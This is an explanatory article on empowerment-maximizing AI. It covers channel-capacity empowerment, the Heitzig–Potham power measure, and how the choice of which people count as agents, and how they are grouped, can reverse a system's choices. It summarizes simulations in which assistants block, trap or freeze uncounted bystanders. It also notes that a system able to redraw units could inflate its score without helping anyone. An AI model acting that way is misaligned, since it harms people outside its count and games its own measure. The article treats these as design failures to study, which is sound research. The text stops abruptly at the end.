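# How an Empowerment-Maximizing AI Divides the World into Agents, and How the Division Changes Whose Control It Counts

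## What an empowerment-maximizing system measures and why it needs a list of agents

An empowerment-maximizing AI is a proposed AI system that aims to preserve or enlarge people's control over their future. It would estimate how many different things people could bring about from their current situation, and choose actions that keep that number high. Most AI systems instead carry out a task or try to work out what a user wants. The idea began in artificial-life research in 2005, as a way to motivate a single simulated creature. Researchers later applied it to a robot's human partner, and most recently to whole populations. The experiments are still small, and most use simulated grids with two or three characters.

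Control always belongs to somebody or something, so the system has to decide which things are agents (things that choose actions) before it can calculate how much control they have. It treats everything else as part of the environment. The choice of agents is obvious in a grid with one person in it, but not in a hospital, where a nurse, a ward team and the hospital itself all act and can all gain or lose options.

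### World models, outcomes and bits

The system uses a world model, which is its internal description of the states the world can be in, the available actions and their likely effects. A state is a full snapshot of the world. In a toy world of one corridor, it might record where the person and the robot are and which doors are open. An action is anything someone can do at that moment, such as stepping left or turning a key. The outcome is the state that follows, either at the next moment or a fixed number of moments later. The model describes effects as probabilities. For example, turning the key might have a 95% chance of opening the door and a 5% chance of jamming the lock.

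Researchers measure control in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such answers are enough to identify one of four equally likely possibilities, and three are enough to identify one of eight. In general, identifying one of $k$ equally likely possibilities takes $\log_2 k$ bits.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, borrowed a tool from communications engineering. An engineer asks how much of a message gets from sender to receiver through a noisy line. They treated an agent's actions as the message and what the agent senses afterwards as the thing received. The mutual information between action $A$ and outcome $S'$ is the amount that the outcome reveals, on average, about the action:

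$$\mathrm{MI}(A;S')=\sum_{a,\,s'} p(a)\,p(s'|a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'|a)}{p(s')}$$

Here $p(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$, $p(s'|a)$ is the chance of outcome $s'$ after that action, and $p(s')$ is the overall chance of that outcome. The agent's empowerment is the channel capacity, the largest value the sum reaches as $p(a)$ varies. It is the most information, in bits, that the choice of action can carry into the outcome.

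Suppose a person is in a corridor with $k$ doors, each of which always opens onto a different room. The person's empowerment is $\log_2 k$ bits. With one door, the outcome is certain before the person acts, so empowerment is 0 bits. Two doors give 1 bit and eight give 3. If the person picks each door equally often, every room has probability $1/k$ overall and probability 1 given its own door, so each logarithm in the sum is $\log_2 k$. No other way of choosing gives more, because $k$ outcomes cannot carry more than $\log_2 k$ bits.

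Having more actions increases empowerment only if they lead to different outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has no control. Unreliable actions also add less empowerment than reliable ones. If the person has two buttons, one for each of two rooms, and each button sends them to the wrong room one time in ten, their empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. If the buttons send them to the wrong room half the time, their empowerment is 0.

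The $p(a)$ that reaches the maximum is used only to score a state, not to predict what anyone will do. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) give the example of an empowerment-maximizing agent that might prefer a spot where it could jump off a cliff, but never jump. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about a version of the measure in which each action may depend on everything the person has seen so far, whereas the 2005 version fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance.

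One of the 2005 experiments shows that an agent's empowerment depends on where the modeller draws the boundary between the agent and the world. The agent lives on an endless square grid and can step in four directions or stay put. After five moves it can be in any of 61 cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61$, about 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby blocks some routes and lowers the figure to as little as 5.86. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent also controls where the box ends up, but only if the agent's sensor registers the box. If it doesn't, the figure is 5.93 everywhere, as if there were no box. The only difference between these two cases is what the modeller counted as the agent's sensor.

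### Why maximize people's control instead of guessing their goals

Salge and Polani set out to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. They object that the laws are written in words such as "harm", which a robot has no usable definition of and which even lawyers disagree about. A robot can, however, calculate a person's empowerment from a model of what the person can do and sense.

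In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but does not damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam, but only while the person is close enough to walk past. A robot that maximizes human empowerment would therefore step into the beam at the right moment, without any rule about lasers. Salge and Polani present this as a heuristic and do not claim that it is a complete robot ethics. They also admit that the time horizon is a serious limit. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead will count a restriction whose benefits arrive in ten years, such as an environmental law, only as a loss of control.

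*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a system that requires information about what people could conceivably want and how they would act if they wanted it, but does not estimate what they do want. Heitzig and Potham reject the economist's instinct to find out what people want and give them that, because human preferences change, behaviour does not fully reveal them, and predictions of them stay uncertain.

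The experiment used a small grid with one person and one robot. A locked door stood between the person and a target cell, and the robot had no information about which cell the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. Each step let the person reach more cells, which was enough to reward the behaviour. The result is only a proof of concept, because with one door and one person, almost any sensible measure of control would reward the same behaviour.

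Heitzig and Potham hypothesize that a system that ignores people's actual wishes can be useful in a richer setting, but this remains an open question. Such a system might well spend its effort on options that nobody will ever use. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a later paper, sketches a compromise in which the system slowly learns which goals are more likely and gives those more weight.

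### The Heitzig–Potham measure

Channel capacity assumes a perfectly competent agent, is not directly related to whether anyone attains a goal, and includes no rule for combining measurements of several people. Heitzig and Potham build a substitute in three steps.

The system first measures the capability of one person $h$ to reach one possible goal $g$, which is a set of states the person might want the world to be in. The capability $C_h^g(s)$ equals 1 if the world is already in one of those states and 0 if the process has ended in any other state. Otherwise, it is the average of $C$ over the possible next states, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. So $C$ is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced slightly for delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal that is certain in two steps has $C \approx 0.98$. To calculate the average, the system uses its model of how this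 person would behave if they had this goal, including their mistakes, and of what everyone else, including the system itself, is likely to do.

The second step adds up the goals to give the person's individual power:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

If the person can choose among $k$ goals and be sure of attaining any of them, every $C$ is 1 and $I_h=\log_2 k$, so the corridor with one, two or eight doors again gives 0, 1 and 3 bits. The two measures differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose someone can choose between two coins, each with its own prize for heads and its own prize for tails. By choosing the right coin, the person can get any one of the four prizes with probability ½, but none for certain. The channel capacity is 1 bit, the same as for two reliable doors, because the prize reveals which coin the person chose. The Heitzig–Potham measure with $\zeta=2$ squares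 each probability, which gives $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ bits.

Their axioms require only that $\zeta$ be greater than 1. They favour 2 because it makes the scores symmetric. In a one-shot choice among $k$ outcomes, full control scores $+\log_2 k$, and pure chance that the person cannot influence scores $-\log_2 k$.

Channel capacity always rises when a person gets another reliable option. Individual power also accounts for human error, so it stops rising once there are enough options to confuse the person. This happens at about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, where $\beta$ measures how precisely the person chooses. For $\beta=3$ and $\zeta=2$, that is 19 options.

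The third step combines the people into one population score:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the score penalizes inequality. The 2025 paper uses $\xi=1$, and the 2026 paper leaves the value open. With $\xi=1$, a person who has $k$ sure options adds $1/k$ to the sum. Someone with one option adds 1, someone with eight adds ⅛, and someone with a million adds almost nothing. The sum has a minus sign in front, so a smaller sum gives a better score. The people with the fewest options make up most of the sum, so the system improves the score most by helping them.

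Suppose the system controls the doors in a building that Ana and Ben share, and has two settings to choose from.

| Setting | Ana | Ben | Total bits | Sum inside the logarithm | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 rooms (1 bit) | 2 rooms (1 bit) | 2 | ½ + ½ = 1 | 0 |
| Uneven | 1 room (0 bits) | 8 rooms (3 bits) | 3 | 1 + ⅛ = 1.125 | −0.17 |

A system that added up the bits would choose the uneven setting, but one that maximizes $P$ would choose the even one no matter how many rooms Ben could gain, because Ana's single room already contributes a full 1 to the sum. Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi=1$ to protect a person's last binary choice in this way.

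The protection holds against gains to at most $2^{\xi}-1$ other people who start with one bit each, which means one other person at $\xi=1$ and three at $\xi=2$. With more people, large enough gains to the others can outweigh Ana's loss. The trade-offs are mild among people with many options. At $\xi=1$, giving two options to one person with 100, or five to someone with 200, makes up for taking one from another person with 100. Heitzig and Potham concede that this much aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights.

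The system scores each action by a long-term version of $P$ that covers future times and uncertain futures, not by $P$ at a single moment. It favours high-scoring actions without always taking the top one, to hedge against errors in the measure.

### Where the list of agents comes in

All of these formulas require someone to decide first who the agents are. Klyubin and colleagues split the world into the agent's sensor, the agent's actuator and "the rest of the system" before they define anything. Salge and Polani make that split twice for the same scene, counting the human as part of the rest of the system when they calculate the robot's empowerment, and the robot as part of it when they calculate the human's. They caution that the robot must first identify the human and the human's possible actions and senses, which they call "not a trivial problem", and they do not address true multi-agent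 empowerment.

In the population score, the list of agents appears as the index $h$ under the summation sign. Each $h$ also needs a set of actions, a set of possible goals and a model of behaviour. Heitzig and Potham include the set of humans in their framework, and under one of their axioms only individuals count. They list the world model's level of detail and the question of who counts as human among the places where the approach could go wrong.

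Leaving someone off the list does no harm if the system's choice doesn't affect that person's power, because by another of the axioms their term cannot then change which of two states has the higher $P$. When the choice does affect their power, leaving them off can harm them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a bystander loses power this way in a simulated 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes, where an assistant learns to raise only the user's empowerment. (The paper's version of empowerment uses the information in the way people actually act, without maximizing over ways of acting.) A layout counts as disempowering if the bystander ends up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acts at random.

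The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 43% of layouts when it could only push boxes, 56% when it could push and pull them, 31% when it could move any box from a distance, and 27% when it could also freeze the bystander in place. In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. The assistant modeled the bystander as a thing that moves at random, but did not include it in the list of agents whose control it counted.

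Assistants that inferred the user's goals still disempowered the bystander in 49%, 61%, 58% and 96% of the same four sets of layouts, though only the last two differences from the empowerment-maximizing assistants were statistically significant. Adding the bystander to the list of agents helped more. Yang and colleagues tested this by having the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Across 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. These trials used tiny worlds with scripted people, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real office or ward. The mechanism, however, requires only that people share a space and that the assistant's list omits one of them.

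Yang and colleagues could assume that each character was one agent. Outside a grid, somebody has to choose the unit, which is whatever counts as one agent when control is measured, such as a person, a team or a firm. A partition divides a set of people into units, with each person in exactly one unit. Ana and Ben can be partitioned in two ways, as separate units or as one. Three people can be partitioned in five ways, and a firm of ten in 115,975. An aggregation rule is the formula that turns the control of many units into one score, and it can be applied only once the partition is fixed. The plain sum in Yang's trial is one such rule and $P$ is another. The result is counted control, the amount the measure credits to its units, which may differ from what the people inside them can do. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote an alternative that avoids partitions by scoring the collective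 power of every possible group at once. For ten people that would mean 1,023 groups, each with its own collective goals.

There are three main ways to supply the list. The designer can stipulate the agents by hand. The system can search its data for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies inside it statistically independent of what lies outside. It then treats the inside as a candidate agent. The system can also run a mechanism intervention, an experiment that changes how a variable responds to its causes. The change must be one that an agent can learn of and adapt to, and the system looks for whatever adapts.

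## How grouping the same people differently can reverse the system's choice

A system can score the same people, with the same options, differently when it groups them into different units, and the difference can be large enough to reverse its choice between two plans. This can happen for two separate reasons. First, an aggregation rule that penalizes inequality counts only inequality between units, so merging people into one unit can hide someone who has no options. Second, people choosing jointly can control an outcome that none of them controls alone, so a group's control need not equal the sum of its members' control.

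The two examples below show one reason each. They are original calculations, not published results.

### Three people whose choices do not interfere

The system has to choose between two plans for three people, A, B and C. Each person picks from their own set of options. Every option works reliably, and nobody's pick changes what happens to anyone else.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 64 options (6 bits) | 1 option (0 bits) | 8 options (3 bits) |
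| Plan Y | 4 options (2 bits) | 4 options (2 bits) | 4 options (2 bits) |

To score a partition, the system needs the number of bits for each merged unit. Suppose A and C form one unit under plan X. Each outcome for the unit combines what A gets with what C gets, so there are 64 × 8 = 512 possible outcomes, or 9 bits, which is the sum of A's 6 bits and C's 3. Bits add up in this way whenever the choices do not interfere with each other. One of the axioms in Heitzig and Potham requires that a single person's power over two unconnected parts of life equal the sum of their power over each part. The calculation here extends that requirement to a unit of several people.

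With $\xi=1$, the population score $P$ is minus the base-2 logarithm of the sum of $2^{-\text{bits}}$ over the units. With three separate units, plan X gives a sum of 1/64 + 1 + 1/8 ≈ 1.141, so $P$ is −0.190. Most of that sum is B's term of 1. If A and B form one unit, that unit has 64 × 1 = 64 options, and B no longer has a separate term. The sum falls to 1/64 + 1/8 ≈ 0.141, and $P$ rises to 2.830.

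| Partition | $P$ under plan X | $P$ under plan Y | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | −0.190 | 0.415 | Y |
| AB together, C separate | 2.830 | 1.678 | X |
| BC together, A separate | 2.830 | 1.678 | X |
| AC together, B separate | −0.003 | 1.678 | Y |
| ABC together | 9 | 6 | X |

The system chooses Plan X exactly when B, who has no choice under that plan, shares a unit with someone. The number of units does not explain the result, because the three partitions with two units do not all lead to the same plan. Nothing in the people's lives explains it either, since each person has the same options in every row.

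A plain sum of bits gives 9 for plan X and 6 for plan Y under all five partitions. The reversal in this example therefore comes from the aggregation rule. With everyone in one unit, there is no inequality between units, so $P$ equals the plain sum.

Other rules that favour the worst-off behave like $P$. For example, a rule that counts only the unit with the fewest bits picks the same winner as $P$ in every row. The winners also stay the same if $\xi$ is set to any value above about 0.53 instead of 1. Below that, aversion to inequality is weaker and plan X wins more rows. It wins all five when $\xi$ is below about 0.25.

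In the score that Heitzig and Potham derive, a higher $\xi$ protects a person's last binary choice more strongly, but merging people into one unit removes that protection at any $\xi$. If A and B are one unit, the score is the same whether A has 64 options and B has one, or A has 32 and B has two. The system could therefore take away B's only real choice without lowering the score, as long as it doubled A's options. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by requiring that only individuals count, so the first row of the table applies and the system chooses plan Y.

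The table also shows that scores from different partitions are not comparable. Under plan Y, $P$ rises from 0.415 to 6 as the units merge, although nobody gains an option. A system that could redraw the units could therefore raise its score without helping anyone.

### The same choice in a firm

In a firm, A might be a manager, B a clerk whose shifts follow a fixed script, and C a technician with some discretion. A scheduling system can choose plan X, which leaves nearly everything to the manager, or plan Y, which gives each of the three a few real choices. It chooses plan Y if it treats each person as a separate agent, but plan X if it treats the whole department as one agent or groups the manager and clerk together as "the manager's office".

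The reversal can happen without extreme numbers. Suppose the system can either give the manager of a ten-person firm 2,048 options and leave the other nine people with no choice, or give all ten people two options each. If it counts the firm as one unit, the firm has 11 bits in the first case and 10 in the second, so the system chooses the first. If it counts each person separately, the first case scores −3.17 and the second −2.32, so it chooses the second.

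Ordinary ideas of control do not settle which unit is right. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a person, a team, a company or even a loose research community can be in control, and a company contains departments and people with goals of their own. On the paper's account, control is also always relative to somebody, so one person or group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control. In plan X, the department can be in control while the clerk is not. Both descriptions are correct, so the designer still has to decide which one the system should act on.

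### Joint choices that no member can steer

In the second example, regrouping the people reverses the choice even when the system simply adds up the agents' empowerment. Under plan J, A, B and C each submit a string of four binary digits, and the outcome is the strings' bitwise parity, where each digit is 1 if an odd number of people wrote 1 in that position and 0 otherwise. If they submit 0110, 1100 and 0001, the outcome is 1011. Each person's string is equally likely to be any of the 16 possibilities, and nobody sees the others' strings.

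Whatever A writes, the outcome is equally likely to be any of the 16 strings, so A has 0 bits of empowerment. The same is true of B and C. Two people acting together also have 0 bits, because the third person's random string still makes all 16 outcomes equally likely. All three together can produce any of the 16 outcomes, which gives them 4 bits.

Under plan K, each person instead gets one private choice between two options. Each has 1 bit, and the trio has 3.

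Parity is an extreme case, but committees really do vote by majority. Under plan M, the three people decide four yes-or-no questions this way. If the other two vote at random, they split half the time, and A's vote then decides the question. The result matches A's vote 75% of the time, which gives A about 0.19 bits per question, or 0.75 bits for all four. Two people who agree to vote together decide every question, so as a unit they have 4 bits.

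| Partition | Total bits, plan J (parity) | Total bits, plan M (majority) | Total bits, plan K (private choices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 0 | 2.26 | 3 |
| Any two together, one separate | 0 | 4.75 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A system prefers plan K to either joint plan if it counts three people, but prefers either joint plan to plan K if it counts one trio. Using $P$ instead of the plain sum does not change which plan is better in any row. The reversal comes from the joint choices. No aggregation rule that uses only the units' scores can remove it, because the trio's 4 bits under plan J do not appear in any member's score.

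In the middle row for plan M, the units' scores add up to 4.75 bits, although all three people together have only 4. This happens because the pair's score is calculated as if the two vote together, while the third person's score is calculated as if the same two vote at random. The total control counted therefore depends on how the people are grouped.

Plan M could describe a three-person management board that decides four questions by vote, and plan K a firm that gives each board member one decision. A system that counts the board as a single agent would leave decisions to the board, whereas one that counts each person as an agent would delegate them. Plan J is closer to a product that works only if three teams' design decisions fit together, when no team can predict what the others will do. The firm can choose the result by coordinating the teams, but no team can control it alone.

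These figures are channel capacities. The Heitzig–Potham measure with $\zeta=2$ would give each person −4 bits under plan J, because it penalizes outcomes that people reach only by luck. Plan K would then win by an even larger margin when the system counts people separately.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

Plan J's score depends heavily on what people know about each other. If A could see the other two strings before writing, A could always write the string that produces the outcome A wants, and would have 4 bits of empowerment alone. If the system scores each person as though they knew what the others would do, the three separate scores add up to 12 bits, and plan J scores higher than plan K under every partition.

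Partial knowledge is enough to change the result. Suppose that in each position, the combined parity of the other two strings takes its likelier value 90% of the time. Each person then has about 2.1 bits under plan J, which wins by about 6.4 bits to 3 even when people are counted as separate units. The two plans tie when the likelier value occurs about 79% of the time.

Heitzig and Potham average other people's behaviour over all the goals those people might have. This treats their behaviour as uncertain and keeps individual scores low in situations like plan J. It can also make other people's freedom count as noise. If the system fixed B's and C's strings, A's score would rise from 0 to 4 bits. The plain sum over three separate people would also rise to 4, more than under plan K, even though two of them could no longer do anything.

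Yang and colleagues saw a related behaviour in their grid trials, where some assistants could freeze the bystander. An assistant that inferred the user's goals repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. They suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. They think the empowerment-maximizing assistant had less reason to freeze anyone because its calculations already allowed for a bystander who moves at random. This allowance would not always be enough, since random behaviour by others can eliminate a person's control, as in Plan J.

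Treating the trio's 4 bits under plan J as the group's control also assumes that the three people can act as a group. Channel capacity gives them 4 bits even if they never speak to each other, because their three strings together determine the outcome. But to get an outcome they have chosen, they need an agreement, such as A and B always writing 0000 while C writes the string they want. Without an agreement, they get a chosen outcome only one time in 16. Chin and colleagues would not say such a group is in control, because they count being unable to come together to choose goals as one way of losing control. If A and B always write 0000, the group can choose its outcome, but C holds all 4 bits. The trio's score is the same whether the three decide together or C decides for everyone.

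The reversal in the first example depends on what counts as a group's goal. The calculation treated every combination of individual results as a separate group goal, so the options multiplied. Suppose instead that the options are meeting times and that a merged unit's only goals are to meet at a particular time. Under plan X, B is free at one time, so a unit that includes B has at most one possible meeting and 0 bits. Under plan Y, if everyone is free at the same four times, any unit has 2 bits. Plan Y then wins under all five partitions, so the reversal disappears. Heitzig and Potham's footnote on the power of groups mentions collective goals but does not specify them, so a designer who merges people must also decide which goals the group can have.

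Unreliable outcomes matter less here. Suppose each person's chosen option works nine times in ten and otherwise achieves nothing they want. With $\zeta=2$, each person loses about 0.30 bits. If the failures are independent, merged units still have the sum of their members' bits, and the winning plan in each row of the first table stays the same. If a single fault such as a network outage stops everyone at once, merging adds bits. Under plan X, the three separate scores add up to 8.09 bits, but the merged trio has 8.70, because all three people's options fail together 10% of the time, whereas with independent failures at least one would fail 27% of the time. Even the plain sum then depends on the partition, although plan X still has the higher sum.

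### Measurements of interacting agents

Researchers began measuring the empowerment of several interacting agents soon after the 2005 paper. They wanted to explain collective behaviour, not to choose units for an AI system, but their results show how large an effect joint choices have in simple worlds.

In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv put two L-shaped agents on an 8 × 8 grid with wraparound edges. The agents could not overlap, and each sensed its own position and between 0 and 6 bits of the other's. An agent's empowerment rose only when the two both could block each other and had information about each other. The values were tiny, below 0.02 bits, because the sensors were noisy and the measure used a single way of acting for all starting positions.

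A second experiment placed up to about 100 agents on a larger grid. Empowerment was highest at medium density. At low density, agents had little around them to sense, and at high density they could hardly move. In a third experiment, 1,000 agents on a 100 × 100 grid each moved toward situations where their own empowerment was highest. They formed dense clusters, some surrounded by a ring of agents like a membrane, and the clusters later dissolved. The experimenters scored each agent separately throughout, so the results do not measure how much control a cluster had as a unit.

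In 2012 the same team, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, came closer to the question of units in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*. They treated two agents as two senders on one shared communication channel and compared how much information the pair's actions could carry into the outcome when the agents chose independently and when they coordinated. One of their channels is the parity rule of plan J with two people and one digit each.

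In their spatial example, two agents stand on a line and each can move left, move right or stay. They can't share a tile. If both try to enter the same empty tile, chance decides which one succeeds. The last two columns below are the team's results for the pair. The column before them is an added calculation. It sums the two agents' individual channel capacities, assuming in each case that the other agent is equally likely to make each of its three moves.

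| Starting position | Two separate agents, total bits | Pair choosing independently | Pair coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2.35 | 2.50 | 2.58 |
| One tile apart | 2.87 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| Two tiles apart | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

When the agents are two tiles apart, they cannot affect each other in one step. Their nine combinations of moves lead to nine different arrangements, so the pair's score is $\log_2 9$ bits, equal to the sum of their separate scores. When they touch, blocked moves leave only six possible arrangements, so the pair's score is $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58 bits. Treating the touching pair as one coordinated unit therefore gives a score about 10% higher than the sum of their separate scores. This increase is far smaller than in plan J and would reverse only a close decision.

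Small changes to what agents can do determine whether the effect exists. When Capdepuy and colleagues removed the option to stay put, the pair had exactly 2 bits of empowerment at every distance, with or without coordination. The agents still collided, but each agent's move affected the final arrangement whatever the other did. People may therefore get in each other's way without their choices interfering in the sense the first example requires.

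Capdepuy and colleagues also searched a large sample of simple channels with two senders, and found none where coordination more than doubled the pair's capacity. They did not prove that this is a general limit. Even if it is, it would not limit the effect of grouping, because it applies to the difference between the same group acting with and without coordination, not to the difference between scoring a group and scoring its members separately. In plan J, the trio has 4 bits whether or not its members coordinate, while their separate scores add up to 0.

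Some later researchers merged agents to reduce computation. Van der Heiden, Salge and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, wanted to measure how much every agent influences every other, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. They replaced the pairwise measures with "joint empowerment", the channel capacity from everyone's actions together to the next state, and described it as the agents' collective empowerment "if seen as a single organism". Joint empowerment is an upper limit on any one agent's empowerment, so a high value does not guarantee that any individual has empowerment. In plan J, for example, the group has 4 bits while its members have none.

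The term "joint empowerment" is easy to misread, because Yang and colleagues use it for the sum of the user's and the bystander's separate scores. That sum would be 0 under plan J.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) kept the agents separate and treated each agent's actions as interference for the others. In one simulation, two agents each turned a pendulum, and an elastic tendon joined the tips. When each agent maximized its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger agent usually held its own pendulum upright and the weaker agent's down. Agents of similar strength could both get their pendulums upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. When the right-hand agent maximized the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand pendulum got upright in many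 cases where it could not have done so alone.

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents. Under ordinary flocking rules, the agents' average empowerment fell as they lined up in one direction. When each agent maximized its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and the average stayed high. They scored only individuals, so it remains unknown whether a flock that moves as one gains control as a unit while its members lose it. In a flock of 100, they had 99 agents maximize the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose as it flew against the direction of the rest, while the other 99 lined up with each other and lost their own freedom of direction.

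## Naming the agents by hand

In all of these experiments, the researchers named the agents by hand before the simulation began. This takes no effort in a grid with two characters, but in a real building or firm it involves several decisions, each of which can change what the system does.

### What the designer has to specify

Suppose the designer of the door system in Ana and Ben's building lists the two of them as separate units. To use the Heitzig–Potham measure, the designer must specify each unit's actions, possible goals and a model of its behaviour. If a night cleaner is not on the list, the world model still has to predict the cleaner's movements, because the cleaner opens and closes doors. But the score will be the same whether or not the cleaner can get out of a room.

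The designer must choose the goals as carefully as the names. Heitzig and Potham warn that a hand-picked set of goals can distort the measure, for example when the designer splits some goals into many more variations than others. Suppose Ana and Ben can reach the same two rooms, but the designer lists Ana's goals by room and Ben's by desk, with four desks in each room. Ana then has 1 bit and Ben has 3. If the system can open a third room to only one of them, it will choose Ana, who appears to have fewer options. If the designer swapped the two ways of listing goals, the system would choose Ben.

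To avoid this, Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state in the world model a possible goal for everyone. The designer then still determines the number of goals by choosing how detailed the world model is. This version can also give someone with no choices a score well above 0, because the formula credits a person with any goal that comes about, whether or not they helped bring it about. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\zeta=2$, someone who has no choices and whose world will pass through nine more states on a fixed path scores about 3.2 bits. The design in the 2025 paper largely avoids this because each course of events there fulfils exactly one goal, so the same person scores close to 0.

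### One named beneficiary

The shortest list names one person. Du and colleagues built such an assistant in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). Channel capacity is hard to compute, so they used a substitute that takes less computation. As Heitzig and Potham describe it, the assistant simulates the person acting at random and measures how widely the final states vary. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues instead approximated empowerment with learned representations of states. Both assistants served one person. According to Yang and colleagues, this line of work did not measure the effect on anyone else.

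The bystander experiments filled that gap. Besides the random layouts, Yang and colleagues followed a few hand-made layouts closely in the first version of their paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*. In one, the assistant pushes a box aside to free the user, and the box then blocks the bystander's way out of a hallway. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did, because the bystander's exit added nothing to its score.

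The two people were not competing, because each got a separate reward for reaching the goal and both could stand on it at once. When the researchers moved the key and the goals to make 110 variations of this layout, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from pushing the box into place.

Changing how the assistant measured the user's control did not help either. Yang and colleagues tried an estimate of empowerment, Du's measure of variation, and two measures of how many states the user can reach. The assistant disempowered the bystander under every measure in all four hand-made layouts. This suggests that a better measure would not have protected the bystander, because the problem was the list of agents whose control counted.

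The figure of 106 out of 110 comes from a layout that the researchers designed around a bottleneck, with the user trapped in a corner at the start, so it is not an estimate of how often this would happen in an ordinary building. Their random layouts were less contrived, but the generator still put boxes next to the user and gave the bystander a clear route to a goal at the start, so the bystander had more to lose than to gain.

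Yang and colleagues also proved a condition under which a bystander must end up worse off than under a reference assistant. The condition multiplies how much more often the assistant closes off a bottleneck than the reference does by the minimum loss to the bystander from each closure. If the product is larger than everything the bystander could gain in other ways, the bystander loses overall. The result is little more than arithmetic, but it gives designers a reason to check doorways, corridors and anything else the assistant can block.

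Adding the bystander to the list protected the bystander but made the user somewhat worse off. This approach also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues think may be unrealistic when there are many of them. Heitzig and Potham sketch a design with, in effect, two lists. The system would assist its current user, but only through actions that it does not expect to lower the whole population's long-run power below the present level. Because this limit applies to the population's combined score, the system could still take options from one bystander if other people gained enough.

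### A fixed set of people who all count alike

In their main proposal, Heitzig and Potham put every human on the list. The set of humans is an input to the calculation and does not change. Two axioms then restrict how the population score $P$ may use it:

- **Individualism:** $P$ depends only on the individual power $I_h$ of each person.
- **Anonymity:** $P$ depends only on how many people have each level of power, and not on who they are.

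Anonymity requires $P$ to stay the same if Ana and Ben swap their bits, so the system cannot favour its owner or its user. An assistant with one named beneficiary breaks this rule whenever a second person is present.

Heitzig and Potham reuse some axioms from welfare theory, the branch of economics that compares distributions of wellbeing, because they see combining people's power as a similar problem. They treat individualism as a first principle. The three-person examples provide a more practical argument for it, because the axioms rule out the merged units that hid person B.

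Anonymity rules out merging some people and not others, because swapping two people's options could then change the score. With A and B in one unit, plan X scored 2.830, but the same partition would score −0.003 if B and C swapped options, leaving C with no choice. Individualism rules out crediting the trio in plan J with 4 bits, because any formula that uses only the members' own scores must give that trio the same score as three people facing a lottery. Both axioms allow merging everyone when their choices do not interfere, since the result is then the sum of the individual scores. A separate axiom rules this out by requiring the score to rise whenever power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one.

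Plan J shows a drawback of individualism. If a jury or a union can achieve something together that no member can control alone, the score doesn't count that shared ability, so a system that maximizes the score has no direct reason to preserve it. Designers who care about collective decisions would have to give up the axiom, for instance by scoring groups as well as individuals.

The published gridworld test, in which the robot unlocked a door for one human in all five runs, does not bear on any of this, because one person can be partitioned in only one way. With one person, $P$ also reduces to $\xi I_h$, so the ranking of states is the same for every positive $\xi$, and the test would have come out the same under any attitude to inequality between people. The 2026 paper contains proofs and no experiments. Heitzig and Potham prove what the robot would do in four situations, from choosing a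 menu size to deciding whether to enable its own pause and destroy buttons, and each involves a single human. They announce a companion paper on estimating the measures at scale and testing them.

The choice of unit may become an issue again in larger tests. To make the calculation manageable, Heitzig and Potham suggest planning with groups of humans and with coarse-grained states and actions, which are described using fewer, broader variables. A system that plans for groups would violate individualism unless it broke each group back down into its members before scoring.

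### When people join, leave or die

A fixed list of agents stops working when somebody is born, moves away or dies. Each person adds a positive term to the sum inside $P$, and a larger sum gives a lower $P$. Adding someone therefore lowers $P$ unless they have unlimited power, and removing anyone raises it. The figures below use $\xi=1$.

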